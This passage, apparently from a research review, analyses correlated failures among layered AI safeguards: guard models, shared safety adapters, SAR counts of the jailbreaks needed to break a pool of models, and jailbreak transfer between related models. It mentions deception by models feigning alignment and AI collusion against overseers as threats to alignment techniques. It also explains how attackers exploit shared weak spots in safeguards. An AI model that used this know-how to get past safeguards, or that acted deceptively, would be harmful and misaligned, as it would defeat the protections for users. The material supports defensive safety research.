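In the same data, adding a second program still had a large benefit. The average program failed on about 700 inputs, and the counts of multiple failures imply that the average pair failed together on about 13. That is 36 times as many as we would expect if failures were independent, but only about one fiftieth of a single program's failures. However, the programs varied a lot, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some three-program voting systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. A good average therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular combination will work well.

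About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding gave wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so bad habits learned at one university do not by themselves explain them.

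Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that casual methods had produced poor programs. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, much lower than the published rates from UCLA. The critics also said that 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson answered that these were only an entry check after the students' own testing, and cited a study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

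The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow varied solutions. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 for a UCLA study that reported different results. Knight and Leveson replied that both programs were small by industrial standards, and that the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms, leaving programmers fewer choices. They also objected that the UCLA researchers counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs often caused failures on the same input. Two guards could similarly miss the same prompt for different reasons.

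The reply is convincing about independence, especially as a NASA-led group that included one of the critics reached the same conclusion with 20 other programs. It is less reassuring about how far the numbers generalize, because Knight and Leveson acknowledge that all the university experiments were limited and that using students was a real problem. They claimed only that independence had failed for their problem, and didn't conclude that multiple versions were useless. Voting among three of their programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. In the NASA study it fell from 0.006 to 0.0002.

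### From accidents to attacks

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that probability applies even when attackers choose their inputs deliberately, because the defender doesn't know which attack will come next, or when. Random inputs in the model represent that uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that the pattern of attacks changes once attackers discover a weakness, since they may then exploit it intensively until someone fixes it.

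That change can undo much of the benefit of a second guard. In the example where a tenth of requests are hard, an attacker who knows which ones are hard will send only those. Each guard then misses 50% instead of 5%, and the pair misses 25% instead of 2.5%. If the attacker tries ten different hard requests and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 94%. The two guards' failures are uncorrelated among the hard requests, yet the pair gives little protection. A correlation measured on one mix of requests can therefore be a poor guide to another mix.

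Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring safeguards separately for each type of attack. Suppose half of the harmful requests are in English and half in other languages. Guard A misses 1% of the English requests and 19% of the others, while guard B misses 19% and 1%. Each misses 10% on average, so a provider that knows only the averages and assumes independence would expect 1% to get past both. If the guards fail independently within each language group, the true figure is 0.19%. For two guards with A's miss rates, it is 1.81%, almost ten times as high.

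A provider that can't assume independence within each type can still calculate an upper limit. If $C_i$ is an attack type and $Q_{A|i}$ and $Q_{B|i}$ are the two miss rates for it, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le \sum_i P(C_i)\min(Q_{A|i},Q_{B|i})$$

Together, guards A and B let through at most 1% of attackers' requests, however correlated their failures are within each language group. Two guards like A could let through up to 10%, the same as one guard alone. Changing the mix of English and other requests doesn't affect the limit for A and B, but attackers can raise the limit for two guards like A to 19% by sending no English requests.

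Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three strategies for making failures less correlated. Separation keeps common causes away from the systems, for example by using separate teams, power supplies or locations, and at best makes their failures independent. The 13 root servers of the internet's domain name system are spread around the world, so a single fire or flood is unlikely to disable them all. If each has its own strong password, an attacker needs about 13 times the effort to guess them all. But if they all have the same software flaw, an attacker who has exploited it on one server can attack the rest with little extra effort.

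Forced diversity makes the systems different, for example by requiring developers to use different algorithms. A provider might require its two guards to have different base models and training data. The guards' failures could then be negatively correlated, but the provider doesn't know in advance whether their weak spots will differ.

With tailored diversity, the provider finds out which requests get past the first guard and chooses or trains the second to catch them, so that ideally nothing gets past both. Littlewood and Strigini think this is more realistic for intrusion detectors than for ordinary software, because a designer can see which cues a detector uses and infer which attacks it will probably miss. A guard model's cues are spread across billions of weights, which makes its misses harder to infer, so the provider would have to test it on many types of request.

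### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the idea of correlated failures to techniques meant to keep highly capable AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, they all fail together with a chance of one in ten billion when independent, but 10% when perfectly correlated. To see which is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

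- Cost: developers can't or won't accept the expense or loss of performance.
- Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- Deception: models learn early in development to pretend that they are aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems work together against their overseers.
- Emergent misalignment: fine-tuning on a narrow task causes bad behavior in many other areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work isn't much easier than doing it.
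- Bad generalization: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

This is a conceptual analysis. Dung and Mai reasoned from the literature about each combination, without running experiments or measuring any correlation, and they call the result highly exploratory. Their table gives these judgments:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
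| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People's ratings steer training | All except cost and collusion |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates answers against written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | All except deception, with cost unclear |
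| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter concepts in a model's internal activity | Deception and bad generalization |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | Cost, with capability jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People split tasks among weaker AIs, then train stronger ones on the results | Cost and bad generalization |

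The paper's text and table differ on four of the 49 combinations. The text lists capability jumps as a problem for Scientist AI, and deception and collusion as problems for iterated amplification, but it does not list bad generalization as a problem for representation engineering.

The three techniques that developers can most easily add to current training methods share five failure conditions, so Dung and Mai consider it risky to rely on them alone. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because bad generalization is the only condition in the table that defeats both. They also argue that research should often favor a less reliable technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others, which is also why two guards with 8% failure rates can beat two with 5% failure rates.

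The table resembles the Eckhardt–Lee model, with conditions in place of inputs, but it has no probabilities. A single likely condition that defeats most of the techniques could matter more than five unlikely shared ones. For customized models, emergent misalignment is probably the most relevant condition, because customers' fine-tuning could cause it by accident. Dung and Mai expect weak-to-strong generalization, debate and both kinds of feedback training to be vulnerable to it. They think representation engineering could probably guard against it, because other researchers have linked it to recognizable patterns in a model's internal activity. If they are right, a provider whose base model learned its refusals from human feedback would gain more from a safeguard that acts on those patterns than from another round of feedback training.

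## Experiments that reuse one safeguard across fine-tuned models

When a provider attaches one safeguard to 1,000 customized models, the resulting systems still differ. The clinic's model and the bank's model were trained differently, and the provider may adjust the safeguard to each of them. Several research groups have recently built safeguards for this kind of reuse and tested them on sets of fine-tuned models.

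### How SafeGene works

The safety adapter SafeGene is the nearest thing to a single part that fits every customer. Wang and colleagues obtain its shared matrices by comparing two versions of a model, neither of which belongs to a customer. They take an aligned model, meaning one that its developer trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tune a copy on 320 harmful examples to weaken its refusals. They then attach a LoRA adapter to every layer of the weakened copy and train the adapter to bring back the aligned model's behavior. The training minimizes

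$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}$ is small when the copy gives safe answers to harmful requests, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$ is small when its next-word probabilities match the aligned model's. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$ penalizes damage to the copy's answers to ordinary requests.

Some layers of the adapter do little for safety or interfere with ordinary tasks. For each layer $\ell$, Wang and colleagues measure the average size of the activations on harmful inputs, $\mu_{h,\ell}$, and on benign ones, $\mu_{b,\ell}$, and compute the score

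$$c_\ell = \max(0,\ \mu_{h,\ell} - \gamma\,\mu_{b,\ell})$$

where $\gamma$ sets how heavily benign activity counts against a layer. They keep the 70% of layers with the highest scores. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, this led to fewer harmful answers than keeping every layer or a random 70%.

Only the last step involves a customer's model. If $W_\ell$ stands for its weights in layer $\ell$ and $\Delta W_\ell$ for the shared adapter's contribution, the protected model has weights

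$$W'_\ell = W_\ell + \alpha_\ell\,\Delta W_\ell$$

Each strength $\alpha_\ell$ starts at 1. A short training run on 64 harmful requests and 64 examples from the customer's task then adjusts it, with a penalty for moving far from 1. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so only about 20 numbers distinguish one customer's adapter from another's.

### What one adapter per base model achieved

Wang and colleagues tested five base models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on four tasks: sorting news articles, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. This produced 20 customized models, and each adapter protected four of them. The 3,013 harmful requests came from three public benchmarks.

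The average attack success rate was 32.2% for the original models. It rose to 39.9% after fine-tuning and fell to 28.4% with the SafeGene adapter, while accuracy on the customers' tasks stayed at about 90%. The benefit varied a lot between base models. The rate fell from 51% to 29% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only from 40% to 36% for Llama-3-8B. Fine-tuning had barely affected GLM-4-9B, yet the adapter cut its rate from 24% to 12%, so SafeGene can add protection that the original model lacked.

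These percentages depend heavily on the judge, a moderation model called Beaver-dam-7B. For the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, it gave average attack success rates of about 43% without the adapter and 32% with it. When Wang and colleagues had a different model judge a sample of 2,400 answers, it counted 80 successful attacks (3.3%) without the adapter and 11 (0.5%) with it. The adapter lowered the attack success rate under both judges, but their rates differ more than tenfold. Task accuracy is also a weak check on false refusals. It would fall if a model refused to sort the news, but it wouldn't reveal that the clinic's model now refuses a nurse's question about overdoses.

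The comparison with other repair methods used Qwen2.5-7B and two of the three benchmarks:

| Method | How it restores refusals | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.5% |
| SafeLoRA | Projects the customer's weight changes onto directions taken from an aligned and an unaligned model | 40.6% |
| SafeMERGE | Merges selected layers with those of a ready-made safety adapter | 37.8% |
| SaLoRA | Repeats the customer's fine-tuning with a fixed safety module in place | 36.8% |
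| SafeGene | Adds one shared adapter at adjusted strength | 33.8% |

All of them kept task accuracy between 90.6% and 91.0%. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, SafeGene's lead was larger, with 32.0% against 42.0% for SafeMERGE. However, every method in the table reuses something across customers, whether a pair of reference models, an adapter or a safety module, so the comparison ranks different ways of sharing. No condition gives each customized model a separately developed safeguard, so the results don't show how much protection a provider gains or loses by sharing.

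### How much of the safeguard is new for each model

Three other methods tailor more of the safeguard to each customer. *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the weights of a model trained on harmful data from those of its aligned original. It adds the difference, called the "safety vector", to each customized model at a strength calculated from that model's own weights. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) presents NeWTral, a "translator" network that converts the weights of a customer's adapter into a safer set. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) leaves the customer's weights unchanged. Its generator network uses a model's activations on 50 sample prompts to produce a small "side network" for that model. The side network then reads the model's activations on each request and triggers a refusal if the request looks harmful.

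| Safeguard | Shared by models with the same base | New for each model | Harmful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGene | Adapter matrices and choice of layers | One strength per layer | 39.9% → 28.4% |
| EnchTable | Safety vector | Overall strength and a reduction for each layer | Code model: 80.2% → 1.9%; math model: 47.1% → 0.6% |
| NeWTral | Translator | All the weights of the repaired adapter | About 70% → 13% |
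| HyperSafe | Generator | Most of the side network's weights | 19–31% → below 1% |

The figures in the last column aren't comparable across methods because the models, requests and judges differ. NeWTral's starting rate is so high partly because Arazzi and colleagues deliberately used base models with no safety training. The repairs also reduced task performance somewhat. EnchTable lowered the code model's score from 67.4% to 64.4%, and HyperSafe lowered one news-sorting model's accuracy by 3.5 points, although its average drop was under one point.

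In SafeGene, the fitted strengths, which are the tailored part, contribute little. On one benchmark, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B averaged 49.6% across the four tasks without the adapter, 36.0% when Wang and colleagues fixed every strength at 1, and 34.6% with fitted strengths. The part that is identical for every customer therefore provided about nine-tenths of the reduction.

EnchTable's strengths matter much more. For layer $\ell$ the repaired weights are

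$$W'_\ell = W_\ell + \alpha e^{-s_\ell}\Delta_\ell, \qquad \alpha = 0.1\,\frac{\lVert \Delta^{\text{task}}\rVert}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

where $\Delta$ is the safety vector, $\Delta^{\text{task}}$ is the change that fine-tuning made to the customer's model, and $s_\ell$ measures how far the two interfere in that layer. In a version of EnchTable that alters only the attention layers, the code model's rate of unsafe answers was 2.9% with this scaling and 80.6% without it. But Wu and colleagues compared the scaling with none at all, so their result doesn't show that different customers need different strengths. Within each layer, the vector also points in the same direction for every customer.

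NeWTral's repaired adapters can be very different from one another. Arazzi and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for weight changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Adapters for eight professional fields, each trained from the start with safety examples, had an average similarity of 0.085. One version of NeWTral's translator produced adapters with an average of 0.083. Another version reached 0.909 because it pushed every adapter toward nearly the same point, which also erased much of the customers' specialist knowledge. The final method blends the two versions and mostly leans toward the one that preserves differences.

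Adapters with different weights may still fail in the same way, though. Arazzi and colleagues also found that the repaired models' internal activity shifted along a common direction, which earlier research had linked to refusals. A disguised request that fails to activate this direction might get past many adapters whose weights look unrelated.

HyperSafe generates a new side network for each model, but these networks may be partly interchangeable. Aliev and colleagues generated side networks for four LoRA-tuned models and used them unchanged on fully fine-tuned versions of the same models. Harmful answers fell from 14.6% to 0.1% on average. Both versions of each model had the same training data, so this doesn't show that the clinic's side network would work on the bank's model. In another test, the generator received no sample prompts from the customer's field. Harmful answers rose only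 from 0.1% to 0.3%, while task accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Tailoring seems to do more to prevent wrongly blocked requests than to catch harmful ones.

### Gaps in the shared part

Aliev and colleagues also ran something close to a common-mode experiment, though they meant it as a test of their training data. The full generator learned from models fine-tuned on 18 datasets. They retrained it without the six instruction-following datasets and used it to protect four models it hadn't seen in training. The rate of harmful answers rose in all four models, and the average went from 0.05% to 4.88%. That is almost a hundredfold increase, though still well below the 21% these models averaged without protection. Task accuracy fell slightly, from 61.6% to 61.4%, so customers who monitored only their own tasks wouldn't have noticed. Removing the math and code datasets instead had almost no effect, so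 a provider can't easily guess which gaps will matter.

The shared part can also fail to cover some adapters. Arazzi and colleagues tried NeWTral on 14 adapters from a public website, and coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, a much smaller improvement than in their main test. For two adapters, the harmful rate rose by 4 and 6 percentage points. In both, the translator left many weight matrices unchanged because it couldn't handle them. Someone with a copy of the translator can also prepare an adapter that stays unsafe after translation. One such adapter answered 85% of harmful questions instead of 2.5%.

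Wu and colleagues tested ten types of attack on three models that had the same safety vector. The unsafe rate fell below 10% for several types, but one type still obtained unsafe answers 25% to 45% of the time from both the code model and the math model. The vector seems to have left this weakness in both models but probably didn't create it, because the aligned Llama model, which has the same architecture, gave unsafe answers to about 60% of these attacks.

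Customers with different safeguards may share weak spots too. SafeGene, EnchTable and HyperSafe all use harmful examples from one public dataset, BeaverTails, to build their shared part. NeWTral's safety examples come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a later dataset with the same lead author. If BeaverTails covers some kind of harm badly and a provider gives the clinic SafeGene and the bank HyperSafe, both safeguards may miss that harm. Existing tests could easily fail to detect the problem, because BeaverTails also supplies the judge and some of the test requests for both methods.

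### Guard models fitted to each customer

A guard model normally has no information about the model it protects. Aliev and colleagues compared HyperSafe with one such guard, Llama Guard 4, on three sets of harmful requests. They reported rates of 6.5%, 6.7% and 53.6% for the guard and at most 0.1% for HyperSafe. The 53.6% is apparently the share of requests that the guard failed to flag. It can't be the share of harmful answers from guarded models, since the same models averaged only 22.4% on that set without any guard. The models would have refused many of the unflagged requests themselves, so the comparison makes the guard look worse than it would be in use.

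In *LS-Guard*, Liang and Liao (2026) argue more directly against using the same guard for every model. They argue that some requests, such as those about self-harm, are dangerous with any model, while others, such as those about money laundering, get a harmful answer from one model and a refusal from another. A guard that ignores this difference will block too much for some models and too little for others.

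Their method begins by sending malicious prompts to six models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three other language models judge whether each answer is safe, and people who checked 100 of these labels found 94.5% of them correct. Liang and Liao then train a single guard with two kinds of LoRA adapter: a central one that learns from all six models' answers, and a specific one for each model. When the guard protects model $m$, each layer computes

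$$\hat{y} = Wx + \gamma\,\text{LoRA}_c(x) + (1-\gamma)\,\text{LoRA}_m(x)$$

where $\text{LoRA}_c$ is the central adapter, $\text{LoRA}_m$ is the specific one, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The training also penalizes overlap between the adapters' weights, so that they learn different things.

Liang and Liao score guards by F1, which combines the share of unsafe cases a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect guard scores 1. LS-Guard averaged 0.927 across the six models, and the strongest competitor, AegisGuard, averaged 0.922. LS-Guard's advantage was larger, between 0.012 and 0.043, on three datasets it hadn't trained on.

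Removing the specific adapters leaves one uniform guard for all six models, so this is the cleanest test of Liang and Liao's argument. It lowered F1 by about 0.02 on average. Removing the central adapter lowered it slightly more, by about 0.03. In a test with three of the models, the best balance was about 70% central. Tailoring therefore helps, but the shared part helps at least as much.

Liang and Liao also point to existing guards that did well with some models and very badly with others. WildGuard, for example, scored above 0.8 for GPT-3.5, Llama and Mistral but below 0.25 for Claude, Qwen and Gemma. The low scores may partly reflect how Liang and Liao labeled the data. If a model refuses most harmful requests, few of its answers are unsafe, and a guard that reacts to the request will raise many false alarms.

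The six models come from different developers, so the results may not carry over to customized versions of one base model. Those versions can also vary a lot in how often they refuse, as Cao and colleagues found, but their weak spots may be more alike. Fitting a guard to the requests a particular model answers badly also addresses correlation across layers, because the guard learns to catch what the model's own refusals miss. This fitting doesn't necessarily reduce correlation across customers, who still share the guard's original weights and its central adapter.

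### Why average rates don't reveal overlap

None of the five papers measures how often the same request defeats several protected models, and the averages they report are consistent with almost any amount of overlap. Suppose that four models with the same SafeGene adapter each give harmful answers to 28.4% of requests. Their average attack success rate is 28.4% whether or not they fail on the same requests. If the same requests defeat all four, an attacker who finds one of them can use it against every customer. If the failures are independent, only 0.65% of requests defeat all four, although 74% defeat at least one.

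Wang and colleagues report rates for each model separately, and the rates were more similar with the adapter. On BeaverTails, the four versions of Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 43.4% to 56.4% without it and from 34.2% to 35.0% with it. For Llama-3-8B, the range narrowed only slightly, from 13.9 percentage points to 12.6. Similar failures would naturally produce similar rates, but similar rates don't establish that the models fail on the same requests, because two models can each fail on a third of requests with no failures in common.

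Arazzi and colleagues come closest to a count by request. They found that NeWTral turned 207 of 1,000 answers from harmful to safe and 61 from safe to harmful, which shows that a shared repair can create new failures. Because these figures compare each adapter with its own repaired version, they don't show whether the new failures occur on the same requests for different customers.

Measuring overlap would require little new work, since the researchers already had a judge rate every answer. They could calculate the failure correlation, $\varphi$, between two customers' models from the share of requests that defeat both, using the same identity as for two layered guards. The models have the same base, and some requests are harder for any safeguard, so their failures would probably overlap even without the shared adapter. A high $\varphi$ alone therefore wouldn't show that the adapter caused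 the overlap. A fair test would measure $\varphi$ for the same customized models with no adapter, with one shared adapter, and with separate adapters built from different safety data. The difference between the last two values would show how much of the overlap comes from sharing the adapter.

The test would also need harder requests than some of these experiments used. HyperSafe's 0.1% failure rate on 700 requests is less than one failure per model, too few to estimate a correlation. Aliev and colleagues sent the requests undisguised, and Wang and colleagues tested only single text requests, without long conversations, other languages or tools. Disguised requests can succeed more than twice as often. Two automated attacks worked on 28% and 33% of prompts against models that NeWTral had repaired, compared with 12% for plain harmful questions. Even a $\varphi$ from such attacks would describe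 only a fixed list of prompts, whereas a real attacker can keep searching for a prompt that works on many models, which is what SAR measures.

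## Experiments on how many attacks it takes to break a pool of models

Attack success rates don't show whether one prompt gets harmful output from every model in a pool or each model needs its own prompt. The transfer rate, the share of other models that an attack found on one model also breaks, is more informative, but it describes only one attack at a time. For example, the best single attack might break three of the five models (60%) in each of two pools. If a second attack breaks both remaining models in the first pool, but the remaining two in the second pool need an attack each, then breaking every model takes two attacks in the first pool and three in the second.

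### Counting the attacks

SAR counts attacks for the whole pool. Take a pool of $M$ models and a harmful request $x$. Let $T_x$ be the set of altered versions of the request that an attacker may use, and let $C(x')$ be the set of models that the version $x'$ breaks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define SAR at coverage $1-\delta$ as

$$\text{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\,\min_{V \subseteq T_x}\left\{\,|V| \;:\; \Big|\bigcup_{x' \in V} C(x')\Big| \ge (1-\delta)M\right\}$$

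SAR is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together break at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the models, divided by the number of models in the pool. If no set of inputs breaks that many, SAR is 1 by definition.

Suppose the available attacks break models {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4} and {5}. Breaking all five models takes all three attacks, so SAR is 3/5. Breaking four takes two attacks (2/5), and breaking three takes one (1/5). If the five models would instead answer anything and a shared guard is the only barrier, any prompt that gets past the guard breaks them all. SAR is then 1/5 however many models the attacker aims to break, which is the lowest possible value for a pool of five if breaking it takes at least one attack.

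When models have some refusals of their own, as they usually do, a shared guard doesn't lower SAR. A guard can only block attacks, so adding one to the first example can't reduce the number needed. If it misses all three attacks, SAR stays at 3/5. If it stops the third, no attack breaks model 5 and SAR for full coverage becomes 1. By this measure, a shared guard is never worse than no guard. Its disadvantage appears only when it is compared with separate guards, which might force the attacker to find more attacks.

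SAR also doesn't measure how hard each attack is to find. Suppose the provider's 1,000 models have no refusals of their own and are split among four guards with no bypass in common. Four attacks break every model, so SAR is 0.004, barely above the 0.001 for a single guard. Yet if the guards fail independently, the chance that all 1,000 models are broken within a year is far smaller with four guards than with one. For a large pool, the number of attacks is easier to interpret than the ratio.

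### The greedy estimate

Nobody has a complete list of the attacks that work on a language model, and even with one, finding the smallest set that breaks enough of the pool can take an impractical amount of computing. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy procedure. They run an automated search for one input that breaks as many models as possible, set the broken models aside, and repeat the search on the rest until they have broken enough of the pool.

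This can use too many attacks. Suppose there are six models and the attacks break {2, 3, 4, 5}, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. The greedy procedure takes the first attack because it breaks four models, and then needs both of the others, although the last two alone would have been enough. If $k^*$ is the true minimum, $\hat{k}$ the greedy count and $\tau$ the number of models to break, then

$$k^* \le \hat{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{\ln \tau}{\alpha}\right)k^*$$

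Here $\alpha$ measures the quality of the search. Each attack the search finds breaks at least $\alpha$ times as many of the remaining models as the best possible attack would. With six models, the estimate is at most 2.8 times the true minimum if the search is perfect ($\alpha = 1$), and at most 4.6 times if $\alpha = 0.5$.

In practice no one can observe $\alpha$, so the formula gives no guarantee for a particular measurement. The estimate is an upper limit, so a pool may fall to fewer attacks than the search found. A drop in measured SAR could also mean that the search works better on the new models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw the same trend with other search methods, so a quirk of one method probably doesn't explain it.

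### Pools of image classifiers

The first experiments tested the measure on pools of 20 small classifiers that recognize handwritten digits. In the low-diversity pool, only the random starting weights differed. The medium-diversity pool also varied the training data and settings, and the high-diversity pool added different network architectures. An attack could alter each pixel slightly, and it succeeded against a classifier if that classifier's answer changed.

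The high-diversity pool had a much higher SAR than the other two when the permitted change was small, and it kept its lead as the permitted change grew. But it was also the most accurate pool, at 99.2% compared with 98.0% for the low-diversity pool, so some of its advantage may come from members that were harder to break individually.

A second experiment separates the two effects better. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a larger classifier as a teacher, had it label 240,000 images, and trained the 20 varied classifiers further on those labels. Each classifier remained about as robust as before, but the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell substantially because the classifiers' weaknesses had become more alike.

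### Language models with the same teacher

The main experiments repeat this with language models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers often use it to pass on the abilities of a stronger model. One pool had six models, five from the Qwen family and one Llama. The other had eight models from five developers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained all of them on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and then on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of attacks needed per harmful request:

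| Pool and target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, break all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models, break half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models, break all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models, break half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

After distillation, the number of attacks needed to break every model fell by 47% in the pool of six and by 29% in the pool of eight. Neither teacher was consistently worse. Before distillation, it took little more than one attack to break half of the mostly Qwen pool, so those models already had a lot in common.

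The six original models were base models with no safety training. They may have resisted some attacks only because they were bad at following instructions. If so, learning to follow instructions would lower SAR even if the models did not come to share weaknesses. However, most of the fall came in the second round, after the models had already learned from one teacher. The eight models in the larger pool had instruction or reasoning training from the start, so their smaller fall is more convincing evidence of shared weaknesses.

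A third pool, of ten small models, also has figures for individual robustness (one minus the attack success rate). After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0% and individual robustness by 5.3%. SAR also fell earlier, after 5% of a pass through the training data, while individual robustness dropped significantly only after about 15% of a pass. The sizes of the two falls are hard to compare because a 5.3% fall in robustness could mean that the attack success rate doubled from 5% to 10% or that it rose from 60% to 62%. The timing is better evidence that the pool lost something that individual tests detected only later.

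All these searches were run with access to every model in the pool. An outside attacker who can't inspect the clinic's and the bank's models would probably need more attempts to find attacks that work on both.

### From a shared teacher to a shared safeguard

The shared element in these experiments was a teacher. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues didn't test any pool with a shared guard model or safety adapter, so their numbers apply to those safeguards only by analogy, and the analogy is better for some than for others.

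A guard doesn't change the customized models' weights, so it can't make their own refusals more alike. A safety adapter does change the weights, as a teacher does, and in a similar way for every customer. But unlike a teacher, the adapter is trained to push models toward refusing, so it could make each one harder to break while making the remaining weak spots more alike. SAR might then rise or fall, and a comparison of shared and separate adapters would have to measure it along with $\varphi$.

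*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) provides some evidence for how a teacher has this effect. In distillation experiments with three teacher-student pairs, the student's internal activity became more like the teacher's as training went on, and bypasses that worked on one model of the pair worked more often on the other. Students of the same teacher would presumably also become more like one another.

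### What models inherit from their base

Customized models share a base model as well as a safeguard. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuned models are more vulnerable to bypasses found on their own base model than to those found on unrelated models. However, in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied models that process images and found that full fine-tuning often prevents the simple transfer of bypasses, though the underlying weaknesses persist.

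In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models to see how much the base model and its pretraining data each affect which jailbreaks succeed. They trained three base models from scratch on each of 25 pretraining datasets, then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same examples in a different order. They sent each model 3,212 prompts designed to get past refusals, 20 times each, and compared which prompts succeeded.

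| What two models have in common, besides safety training | Correlation of success rates across prompts | Success of one model's most effective prompts on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 99% |
| Pretraining data, but separate training runs | 0.811 | 93% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 92% |

The last column shows how often the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model succeeded on the second model, relative to their success rate on the first.

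Models from the same base had nearly the same weak spots. A new training run on the same data changed those weak spots almost as much as training on new data did. Of 91 types of bypass, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on a second model from the same base in 67% of pairs. When the second model came from a new training run on the same data, this happened in 27% of pairs.

The last column is discouraging for a provider hoping to gain safety from using varied models. An attacker who takes the prompts that work best on one model and uses them on another with a different base and different pretraining data loses only about 8% of their success. More varied safety training might help more, since all the models had the same kind. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data for one group of base models, the gap between shared and separate bases stayed about the same, but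 they only compared models trained on the same safety data.

The 0.984 is probably too high for real customers. The clinic and the bank fine-tune on different data, whereas these pairs differed only in the order of their training examples. The models also had at most 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Attacks replayed on other models

Variety among models looks more protective in tests of AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that authorize payments, ran each attack against 14 models. At its middle levels of difficulty, 83 of 2,809 attacks obtained a forbidden transfer from at least one model. Of those 83, 43 worked on exactly one model, and none worked on more than five. The full counts show that defeating all 14 models would take at least four attacks.

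At the level where the prompt told the models to comply, 13 attacks each defeated 13 of the 14 models. A single shared instruction removed most of the protection that using different models had provided. *APort Vault* also cautions that switching to another model would probably stop a known attack without making the system safer in general.

Public competitions have found more overlap. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), attacks designed for one model often worked on others, which suggested shared vulnerabilities and a risk of correlated failures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) notes that its transfer figures may be too high because participants could see which attacks succeeded on one model and adapt them for the next.

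### Correlated errors among language models

Much larger datasets exist for ordinary mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong on the Helm leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement must come from wrong options that would tempt anyone.

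On Hugging Face, having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 points more often. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, so a customer who picked both for variety would have gained almost nothing, even though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

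Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If all employers use the same model, three-quarters of applicants get no interviews. With 20 employers choosing among different models, about 20% got none, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent and random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the result suggests that different guards could still wrongly refuse many of the same nurses.

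Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions by chance. The basic form of the correction is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

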